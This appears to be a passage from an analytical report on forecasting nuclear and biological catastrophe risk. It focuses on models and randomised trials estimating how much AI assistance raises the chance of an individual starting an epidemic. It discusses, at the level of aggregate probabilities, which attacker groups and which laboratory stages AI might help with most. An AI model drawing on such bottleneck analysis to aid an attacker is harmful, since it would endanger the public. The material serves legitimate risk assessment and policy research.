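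It isn't clear whether the experts or the superforecasters deserve more trust, because the superforecasters' record is mostly on short-range questions. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, checked 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. This slightly favours the experts, although the generalists were not superforecasters and predicting the spread of weapons is different from predicting war.

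Other forecasts fall in a similar range. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, professional forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%. Alexander Sorg presented the 5% and 1% medians again in October 2025 at the Belfer Center's Harvard seminar *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, but those forecasts date from spring 2024.

### Why estimates of escalation differ so much

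*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), a pilot study by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, looked more closely at the disagreement. It brought 36 specialists and skilled forecasters to three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China. Participants in each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each with 25 people already dead. They estimated the chance of escalation through five stages: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by America's adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear strike on an American state.

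The participants' estimates differed enormously, by twenty orders of magnitude for the last stage of one Chinese crisis. If that crisis happened once a second, the average wait for a strike on an American state would be eleven seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

The estimates differ so widely partly because they multiply the probabilities of five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance ends up with 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% ends up with 1 in 10 billion. Participants also disagreed about how a war would unfold. Each tended to think one sequence of steps was much more likely than the rest, but for every crisis the group named at least five different sequences as the most likely. They also disagreed about whether the original dispute would still matter once someone had used a nuclear weapon.

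Kwong and colleagues found no relationship between people's field of expertise and their estimates. This is consistent with the fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters in the larger survey, because a fivefold difference would be very hard to detect among 36 people whose answers varied this much.

In about two thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war was more likely to stop after the adversary's first regional use than to escalate. If they are right, the chance of any nuclear use is well above the chance of a war that kills 10 million people, so an analyst can't use one as the baseline for the other.

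### The biological record

Biological catastrophes can start in four ways, but only natural pandemics have happened often enough to estimate a rate for events with very high death tolls. Since 1900, two pandemics have clearly killed more than 10 million people within five years: the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19. (HIV has killed more than 40 million, but over four decades.) Two in 126 years is about 1.6% a year, with a 95% range from 0.2% to 5.7%. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and if it came from a laboratory, the estimated rate for natural pandemics would halve and COVID-19 would count as the first laboratory accident of this size.

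Pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times, usually causing few or no deaths. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military facility killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. An influenza strain that returned in 1977 after two decades' absence and spread worldwide may have come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If all escapes were reported, analysts could estimate how often small ones happen. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, they would also need to know how likely an escaped pathogen is to spread out of control, and there is hardly any data on that.

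State bioweapons programmes have been large but have rarely led to mass attacks. The biggest, the Soviet Union's, employed 9,000 scientists at its height and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons each of smallpox and plague. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad 2023) quotes a bioweapons specialist who judged that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague and other diseases during the Second World War, and some estimates put the deaths in the hundreds of thousands. The number of state attacks that killed at least 100,000 people may therefore be one rather than zero, but a single disputed event in a world war is weak evidence about the rate today.

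Lone attackers and small groups have killed very few people with biological weapons. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 22 people with chemical weapons, but its attempt to make an anthrax weapon failed. This record might be enough to estimate the rate of small attacks. It includes no catastrophe, so only the zero-event formulas can be used to estimate that risk. For eighty years without one, they give 1.2%, 0.6% and 3.7%, the same as for nuclear war.

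### Ord's estimate and Thorstad's criticism

The historical record contains little evidence about engineered pandemics, so estimates of their risk rely mainly on arguments about technology. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. At a constant rate, the second figure is about 0.034% a year. Ord uses "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, which is far worse than 10 million deaths.

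Ord defends the higher figure by arguing that biotechnology is becoming cheaper and more widely available, so more people will be able to do great harm, and a few of them may want to. He also points to laboratory escapes, the Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad accepts many of these facts but argues that they don't justify an estimate of 1 in 30. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, and civilisation there recovered. A thousand-page study for the US government examined the risks of research that makes pathogens more dangerous. It modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. Thorstad also denies that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity, and says that Ord asks what such a group might do with better technology when he should give an argument.

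Steven, a commenter, replied that the record of amateur biology in 2023, or of a Soviet programme using the science of 1985, is little evidence of what people could do in 2085. There can't be direct evidence about that yet. Another commenter answered that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so it isn't obvious how the balance will change, and that past trends might still help. For example, researchers could check whether laboratory accidents became more common as reading DNA became cheaper, and extrapolate. That commenter still expected the risk to rise, but thought Ord's figure was high and its derivation unclear.

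Steven also objected to Thorstad's remark that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would not produce a single existential catastrophe. He argued that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier.

Thorstad shows that Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is a personal judgment without a calculation behind it, but he doesn't derive a better number. His criticism is also much stronger for existential catastrophe than for smaller disasters. He cites 80 million deaths as falling short of an existential threat, but that is eight times the 10 million threshold. Someone could accept all his criticism of Ord's estimate and still think that an engineered pandemic killing 10 million people was fairly likely this century.

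### Baselines that already include AI

Ord published his estimate in 2020, but it covers a whole century, so it includes whatever he expected AI to do to biological risk. This problem is worse for forecasts made since about 2022, because by then most forecasters expected rapid progress in AI. Using these forecasts as estimates of the risk without AI usually makes the risk AI adds look too small.

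Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2% without capable AI and 1.2% with it, and a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that capable AI will exist. A consistent forecast is then

0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 1.2% = 0.6%.

An analyst who mistakes this for the risk without AI will conclude that AI adds 0.6 percentage points and doubles the risk. In fact, AI adds one percentage point and multiplies the risk by six. The 0.3% baseline in the epidemic survey has the same weakness. If AI lowers a risk, the same mistake makes the benefit look smaller than it is.

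The 2024 nuclear survey contains direct evidence of this contamination. Williams and colleagues asked about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would assess the dangers of AI in their nuclear command systems and stop using high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. The organisers had told them to count only the effects of the policy itself, so their original forecasts must have included some risk from AI. Reducing the experts' 5% forecast by a fifth gives 4%, or 0.19% a year instead of 0.24%. This still isn't a baseline without AI, because the policy doesn't cover other nuclear states or the other ways AI could raise or lower the risk.

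One remedy is to use older estimates, since few of the experts behind them can have had modern AI in mind. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29% that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within fifty years, or 0.68% a year. A 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office found a median of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year, although Scouras notes that the answers ranged from 0 to 100%. But these experts were forecasting any nuclear attack, however small, and their estimates also leave out later changes other than AI, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

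Even recent surveys can be hard to compare. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated about a 0.06% chance per year that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, slightly higher than the 2024 group's estimate for only 10 million deaths. Differences this small between surveys shouldn't be given much weight.

Conditional questions are a better remedy. If forecasters give their overall forecast, the chance that capable AI arrives, and the risk if it does, the analyst can work out the risk without it:

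risk without AI = (overall forecast − chance of AI × risk with AI) / (1 − chance of AI).

In the example, (0.6% − 0.4 × 1.2%) / 0.6 gives the original 0.2%. It is safer to also ask forecasters directly for the risk without AI and compare their answers with the formula's result. If the formula gives a negative number, the forecaster's answers contradict one another. Asking the same people about the risk with and without AI also avoids mistaking disagreements between two groups for an effect of AI.

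Forecasters who are asked to estimate the risk if AI progress stopped in 2027 may wonder why it stopped. One plausible reason is a war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and such a war would raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Forecasters who had this war in mind would give a higher estimate than if they imagined a deliberate halt. Forecasters should therefore be asked to suppose that AI stops improving while everything else stays as they would otherwise expect.

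Historical rates are the least affected by AI, since almost all of the past eighty years passed without capable AI. For nuclear war, however, they are consistent with an annual probability anywhere from nearly zero to 3.7%. An analyst can use them to check whether a forecast is plausible and use conditional questions to estimate the baseline.

Removing the effect of AI in command systems from the experts' nuclear forecast lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points a year, far less than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. But if AI actually added 0.1 points a year to nuclear risk, leaving those 0.05 points in the baseline would make us underestimate AI's effect by half.

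## From AI assistance to the added probability of an epidemic

A test can show that an AI model answers virology questions as well as a specialist. To work out how much that adds to the chance of an epidemic, an analyst also needs to know how many people want to cause one, what stops them now, and how often an attack would spread. Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI devised a six-step procedure for getting from a test result to a probability. They tried it on cyberattacks but designed it to cover biological weapons too.

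### The six steps

1. Choose scenarios. Nobody can model every possible attack, so Murray and colleagues sort attacks by who carries them out, against whom and by what means, and then pick a representative set.
2. Break each scenario into factors. They use four: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the harm if it does.
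3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of each factor when attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as an AI system's score on a set of test tasks or its effect in a trial.
5. Estimate the uplift. Experts judge what each factor would be if AI reached a given level on the indicators.
6. Combine the factors, carrying the uncertainty in each one through to the total.

Company safety policies mostly set limits on what an AI model can do, which is only the source of the danger. Some abilities may be dangerous only in combination, and a separate limit on each would miss this. A numerical estimate of risk can be checked against what happens. If a risk model predicts that AI will raise damage tenfold and damage stays flat, the risk model needs correcting.

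Anterola and colleagues applied the procedure to biological risk in July 2026 and concluded that there was too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. The figures below are therefore most useful for showing which assumptions the answer depends on.

### A model of attacks by individuals

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a worked estimate for a scenario in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The expert survey behind this report's opening example used a threshold ten times higher.

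The model multiplies six terms:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic.

"People" means those with enough money to try. Laboratory success is the chance that such a person could produce a virus under ideal conditions. Operational success is the chance that someone who could do so would overcome the practical obstacles outside an ideal laboratory, including the police. Intent is the share of people who would try in a given year, and escalation is the chance that a completed attack becomes an epidemic. Multiplying the first five terms for each group of people and adding the results gives the yearly probability of an epidemic.

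Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who complete a laboratory task about as hard as producing an influenza virus. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The trial's control group has the internet and AI models about as good as the best of 2023, so "without AI" here means without the progress since 2023.

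The table shows Righetti's single best figures for three groups. Where AI changes a figure, the new value follows the arrow.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
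| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

For science graduates without AI, the calculation is

20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.00000003 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

The combined probability of an epidemic from the three groups is 0.17% a year without AI and 1.38% with it. AI therefore adds about 1.2 percentage points and multiplies the risk by about eight.

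Intent is the hardest term to estimate. Righetti judges from past cases that about two science graduates in thirty years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, which is about 0.01 per million a year. He also compares such attacks with attempts by Americans to assassinate their president, which occur at a rate of nearly 0.1 per million. His estimate of 0.03 lies between these rates, with a 90% range of 0.003 to 0.3.

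### Why the published results are lower

Righetti's published results are 0.15% and 1.05%, below 0.17% and 1.38%. Part of the gap comes from the operational row. This row gives the chance of success, although he labels it in his summary tables as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped". In his detailed table, he calls it a success rate and multiplies it by the number of people who succeed in the laboratory to get the number who could carry out an attack. He also explains that PhDs get the higher figure because they are better able to overcome the obstacles. A reader who believed the label would use 33% for PhDs and 67% for everyone else, which would leave the baseline at 0.17% but raise the risk with AI to 2.4%.

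The figure also varies. For the two groups without PhDs, it is 33% in the executive summary, 26% in the main tables and 50% in one sentence of the text. Using 26% gives 0.16% and 1.14%, which are close to the published results. Using 50% gives 0.20% and 1.96%.

The remaining gap comes from how Righetti combines the terms. He gave each one a range, ran 100,000 simulations and published the medians. But some of the single figures in the table are closer to averages, which are higher than medians when a range has a long upper tail. For example, he gives PhDs a 20% chance of laboratory success, with a 90% range from 5% to 50%. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, as he usually assumes, its average is 20% but its median is only 16%. Multiplying several figures like this gives a result above the simulated median. Adding up three groups with long upper tails has the opposite effect, so the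 two methods give fairly similar results.

For most decisions, the average is a better figure than the median. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should plan for about 5%. Righetti's 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. If both are roughly lognormal, the averages are about 0.35% and 2.6%, so AI adds more than two percentage points to the average, compared with 0.9 to the median.

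Righetti's estimates of expected deaths, 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, have the same problem because they are also medians. Multiplying his point estimates gives about 4,300 and 34,000 deaths a year.

### Where the added risk comes from

Without AI, most of the risk comes from the 150,000 PhDs, even though there are more than a hundred science graduates per PhD. With AI, science graduates are the main source. They account for 0.83 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds, or about 70%. People with neither qualification account for about 20% and PhDs for 10%. AI helps PhDs less because their success rate is already 20% without it, so it can't rise elevenfold.

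Only part of this increase follows directly from the trial that Righetti imagines. The table introduces his changes one at a time.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Other people's rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| PhDs' rises from 20% to 40% | 0.81% |
| Intent doubles among people without PhDs | 1.38% |

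The trial result accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the added risk. The other 0.8 come from judgments about people outside the trial and about motivation. Nearly half of the added risk depends on Righetti's reasoning that if AI made an attack much more likely to succeed, more people would think it worth trying. That is plausible, but no laboratory trial could confirm it.

The order of the changes matters because the terms multiply. Doubling intent would raise the risk by only 0.05 percentage points before laboratory success improved, but by 0.57 points afterward. An analyst who estimated each effect separately against the baseline and added them up would underestimate the total increase by about half a percentage point.

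Righetti also points out that few attackers would keep trying for long. He assumes that of those who put in at least a month of effort, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. Most novices who could succeed today are among the most persistent, so AI would have to make a big difference within three to six months to raise the group's success rate much. A trial that lasts only a few weeks or pays participants to continue may therefore be a poor guide to this term.

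### Larger epidemics

The results so far are for epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. Righetti estimates that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. If that range describes individual epidemics, about 95% of them would pass the survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths, so switching to that threshold would barely change the results. That share may be too high, because small natural epidemics are much more common than large ones.

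On the same reading, only about one epidemic in twenty kills at least 10 million people. The yearly chance of an epidemic that large is then about 0.008% without AI and 0.05% with it, so AI adds less than 0.05 percentage points.

In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI or some other tool also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10,000 people rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. But the range for deaths now extends to 100 million, so perhaps a quarter of epidemics would kill more than 10 million people. The yearly chance of an epidemic that large rises about sixfold, from 0.05% to about 0.3%.

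### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters read a draft of Righetti's report and entered their own figures. Righetti suggested that each spend about five hours on this. They then saw one another's answers and could revise their own.

| | Without AI (90% range) | With AI (90% range) | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 0.9 points |
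| All eleven reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 0.5 points |
| The six specialists, median | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) | 0.4 points |

The specialists expected AI to give novices less help than Righetti expected. They thought it would increase the number of people able to produce a known virus from 75,000 to 350,000, while he expected an increase from 89,000 to 981,000. One reviewer did not believe AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems, and another expected a stronger effect than most people do. A third considered raising the figures for intent but decided this was too speculative.

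The reviewers' opinions differed more than the medians do, and for several terms some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The medians may also be too close to Righetti's figures, because the reviewers had read his estimates and reasons before giving their own. With only eleven reviewers, the difference between 0.9 and 0.5 points is too small to mean much.

Righetti warned the reviewers about a bias that affects any model of this kind. When people estimate a chain of probabilities, they often forget that each one is conditional on success at all the earlier stages. A science graduate who has succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable, and so more likely than most graduates to succeed at the next stage. Ignoring this makes the overall probability too low. Righetti therefore asked the reviewers for an overall judgment as well as the separate terms, and let that judgment differ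 from the product of the terms.

### Asking for the total directly

Researchers can also ask people for the probability directly instead of estimating the separate terms. In 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for thirteen hypothetical cases in which language models reached a stated level of ability by early 2026.

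The specialists' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Several other AI abilities had effects of similar size. The generalists gave similar answers.

The survey also asked about safeguards. The specialists' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the safety rules, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures would cut AI's added risk by nearly 90%, from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1. These are forecasts, and companies and governments may not be able to make the measures work that well.

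Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, then tested existing models with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025. Models could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, another ability in the survey.

Taken literally, the specialists' answers meant that the risk for 2028 was already 1.5%, five times their own forecast. But 1.5% may be too high, because people who thought AI was years from passing the test may have imagined that a model able to pass it would also have many other abilities, which o3 may have lacked. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after learning that AI had helped novices in a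 laboratory trial less than they had expected.

The 0.3% estimate already allows for some chance that AI would reach these abilities by 2028. If a typical specialist put that chance at 10%, the risk without these abilities would be (0.3% − 0.1 × 1.5%) / 0.9, or about 0.17%.

The survey and Righetti's model give similar estimates, since one multiplies the risk by five and the other by seven. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. Righetti used the survey's answers as evidence for several terms in his model, and his five superforecasters had taken part in the survey.

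They also measure different things. The survey covers all human-caused epidemics, including those from laboratory accidents and attacks by states, while Righetti's model covers only attacks by individuals and very small groups. If both baselines were right, these attacks would account for about half of the risk from human-caused epidemics. That seems a lot for a kind of attack that has never succeeded, so Righetti's baseline may be too high or the survey's too low.

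### New attackers and existing ones

If AI both attracts new attackers and makes attacks easier, multiplying the two effects can give the wrong answer. Cyberattacks are a good example because there are already many attackers to compare the newcomers with. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, with separate effects of AI on the number of attackers and the chance of success.

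Suppose that 1,000 criminals each attempt one attack a year and 10% succeed, so 100 attacks succeed. AI then raises their success rate to 15% and leads another 1,000 people to make one attempt each, of whom 3% succeed. The new total is 150 + 30 = 180, an increase of 80. An analyst who applied the original group's 15% to all 2,000 people would predict 300 successes, an increase of 200, and would overstate the increase by a factor of 2.5.

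In this example, AI helped every attacker and successful attacks rose by 80%, but the average success rate fell from 10% to 9% because half of the attackers are now beginners. Someone who looked only at that average might make the opposite mistake and decide that AI didn't help attackers. The safest method is to estimate existing and new attackers separately. Anterola and colleagues' cyber model doesn't do this, since it uses the same chance of getting through each stage of an attack for skilled and unskilled attackers.

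Righetti deals with part of the problem by using three groups. If people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed, his figures for intent imply about 2.6 attempts a year without AI and 5.2 with it. All the extra attempts come from people without PhDs. At those people's success rates, the extra attempts add 0.57 percentage points to the yearly risk. If those people succeeded as often as PhDs with AI do, the extra attempts would add about 14 percentage points.

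Comparing these implied attempts with recorded ones gives a rough check on the term for intent. Righetti cites a database that records 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year. This is lower than the implied rate, so either the public record misses most attempts, as some of the experts he interviewed believe, or his figures for intent are too high.

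The same problem arises within each group. The 1% of science graduates who could succeed in the laboratory without AI are probably unusually skilled and determined, which is why Righetti set their chance of operational success above the roughly 20% he would expect of novices in general. The other 10%, who succeed only because AI helps them, are likely to be more ordinary. Righetti gives them the same chance because he assumes that AI's help with planning makes up for the difference. If it didn't, and everyone without a PhD who got through the laboratory stage because of AI had a 20% chance of operational success, the total risk with AI would be 0.97% instead of 1.38%, and the added risk would fall by a third.

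### Human and AI estimators

A model with dozens of terms needs many expert judgments, and few people know both AI and the field in question. Murray and colleagues therefore tried using AI as well as human experts for their cyber models. Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the terms of one model, and language models acting as experts also produced estimates.

The language models' estimates were close to the specialists' for probabilities but differed much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. For these quantities, the language models often estimated that AI would make far less difference. As a result, they estimated a lower total risk, and the gap grew as the tasks that AI was assumed to have mastered got harder. Their estimates were also more confident, especially for the most capable AI.

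Two estimates of a probability can differ only so far because neither can exceed 100%, but estimates of the number of attackers have no such limit. Moderate disagreements about several quantities also compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If specialists' figures for the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage per attack are each 2.2 times as high as the language models', their estimate of the total damage will be more than ten times as high.

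Nobody knows which set of estimates was closer to the truth, because there is no record of the attacks that future AI will make possible. The language models' greater certainty isn't evidence that they were right, and agreement among several of them may only mean that they were trained on similar text. An analyst who uses AI estimators should report their results separately from the specialists'. If specialists estimated one scenario and AI estimated another, the difference might come entirely from who did the estimating. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

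In Righetti's model, intent and deaths per epidemic are the terms most open to this kind of disagreement. Both already have 90% ranges that span a factor of a hundred, even though people made all the estimates.

### States and trained groups

Righetti leaves out states and any group of more than five people, which would exclude the cult Aum Shinrikyo. He chose individuals partly because they are the least able to succeed today, which gives AI the most room to make a difference. He also leaves out accidents and diseases that don't spread from person to person. Because of these omissions, he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI that passes his two tests.

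The groups missing from Righetti's model could matter even if AI helps them much less. Rose and colleagues (2024), whose expert estimates Righetti cites, gave "somewhat capable groups" a 40% to 50% chance of success and novices at most 5%. Suppose one such group attempts an attack every fifty years, with a 45% chance of success and the same 20% chance that a successful attack becomes an epidemic. The yearly risk is 0.02 × 0.45 × 0.2, or 0.18%, about as much as from all the individuals in Righetti's model without AI. If AI raised the group's chance of success to 70%, it would add another 0.1 percentage points. That would multiply the group's risk by only 1.6, but the added risk would be a quarter of what the imagined trial result adds for science graduates.

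We can only guess how often such groups would try, and for states the other terms in the estimate are almost as uncertain. A state with a weapons programme may already have the necessary skills, so help that greatly improves a novice's chances might make little difference to it. But it has the staff and equipment to use more advanced help, which could make a weapon deadlier. States may therefore account for a larger share of the added risk of an epidemic that kills 10 million people than of one that kills 10,000. The safeguards in the 2025 survey would also do less to stop a state that can train its own models and make its own materials.

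Righetti also leaves out any new safeguards and any help that AI gives to defenders. His result may therefore be a lower bound on the risk AI adds by helping attackers of all kinds, but not on the net change in risk. If AI halved the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, for example by speeding up detection and vaccines, the total with AI would fall from 1.38% to 0.69%, and the added risk from 1.2 percentage points to about 0.5. The same improvement would also reduce the risk from states, accidents and perhaps natural pandemics, which his model excludes.

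## What trials show about how much AI helps people

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps people do a task. Researchers assign participants at random to two groups and give both groups the same work. One group can use AI and the internet, and the other only the internet. Because chance decides who gets AI, neither group should be much more skilled or motivated than the other, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. The figure that a risk model needs is

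uplift = share who succeed with AI − share who succeed without it.

The 10-point gain that Righetti assumed for science graduates is one such figure. His imagined control group also had the best AI models of 2023, so the gain should, if anything, be larger in a trial whose control group has only the internet.

### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Righetti was a senior author.

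For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, and participants could try a task as often as they liked. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, chose a virus that is safer to study than influenza and generally easier to make.

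The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The 76 people in the control group had search engines, videos and scientific papers. The scientists who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be completion of all three core tasks, because someone who fails at any one of them can't make the virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed all three. Active Site also published the success rates for each task:

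| Task | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring tiny amounts of liquid) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The P value for the main measure was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI helped people finish, and hardly any evidence that it held them back, since two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

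AI seemed more useful for parts of the work, most clearly cell culture. The AI group succeeded at that step about six days sooner, and its success rate was 14 percentage points higher, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success rates was 17 points and statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who fails an early step also misses the later steps of that task. A separate analysis of how far each person got gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

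Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses each task's results to improve the estimates for the others. It suggested that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical single task of this kind, the estimated factor was 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

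The trial also supports Righetti's warning about multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed all three core tasks. In the control group, 6.6% did so, because the same few people tended to succeed at everything. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, the figure would have been about 2% (0.18 × 0.12).

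### Whether a 10-point gain is still possible

The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's. A standard formula for the difference between two proportions gives a 95% range of about −10 to +7 points, which excludes a gain of 10. Hong and colleagues instead report the ratio of the two success rates, which was 0.79, with a range from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the control group's 6.6% by 2.62 gives 17.2%, a gain of nearly 11 points, so a 10-point gain falls just inside the range by this method.

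The range for the difference is the better guide, because the second calculation treats the 6.6% as exact even though it comes from only five people. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 16.6%, about 13 people in the AI group should have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would be about 1 in 400. A 10-point gain is therefore very unlikely for novices who use mid-2025 models for eight weeks.

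The trial could easily have missed a smaller gain. If AI had nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 12.3%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A trial would need about 1,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase.

Before the results came out, specialists and superforecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points or a ratio of 2.25. The trial's results make a 15-point gain very unlikely but are still consistent with a ratio of 2.25. The forecasters were wrong partly because they underestimated how hard the work is without AI. When choosing the size of the trial, the organisers had assumed even higher success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

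It also matters whether the trial's result is applied as a ratio or a difference when a risk model uses a different baseline from the trial's. Righetti gave science graduates a 1% chance of laboratory success without AI. If the Bayesian factor of 1.32 applies to them, their chance rises to 1.32%, and the yearly probability of an epidemic rises by about 0.01 percentage points. In the trial, the same factor would mean a gain of about 2.1 points. Adding 2.1 points to the graduates' 1% would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic by about 0.08 points. Both increases are far below the 0.4 points that came from the imagined 10-point gain.

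### Larger gains on written tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains in work done at a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and longer problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

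The study's design was less uniform than the Active Site trial's. Ten people with no science background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 people with science and programming backgrounds worked under only one condition. The 4.16 figure is also a poor multiplier for a risk model, because it measures accuracy on test questions rather than success at a long project.

AI working alone often scored higher than novices who were using it. A novice could therefore do better on a written test by copying the AI's answer, but someone still has to do laboratory work by hand.

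By mid-2026, researchers had published at least eleven comparisons, from nine studies, between people with and without AI on biology tasks. Only two of the comparisons took place in a laboratory.

| Participants | Written or computer-based comparisons | Of these, statistically significant gains | Laboratory comparisons | Of these, statistically significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
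| People with some training | 3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Experts | 3 | 1 | 0 | – |

The other laboratory trial, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, had ten participants and found a slight advantage for AI that could easily have been chance. Counting significant results can mislead when most of the trials are this small, because a real effect would often fail to reach significance.

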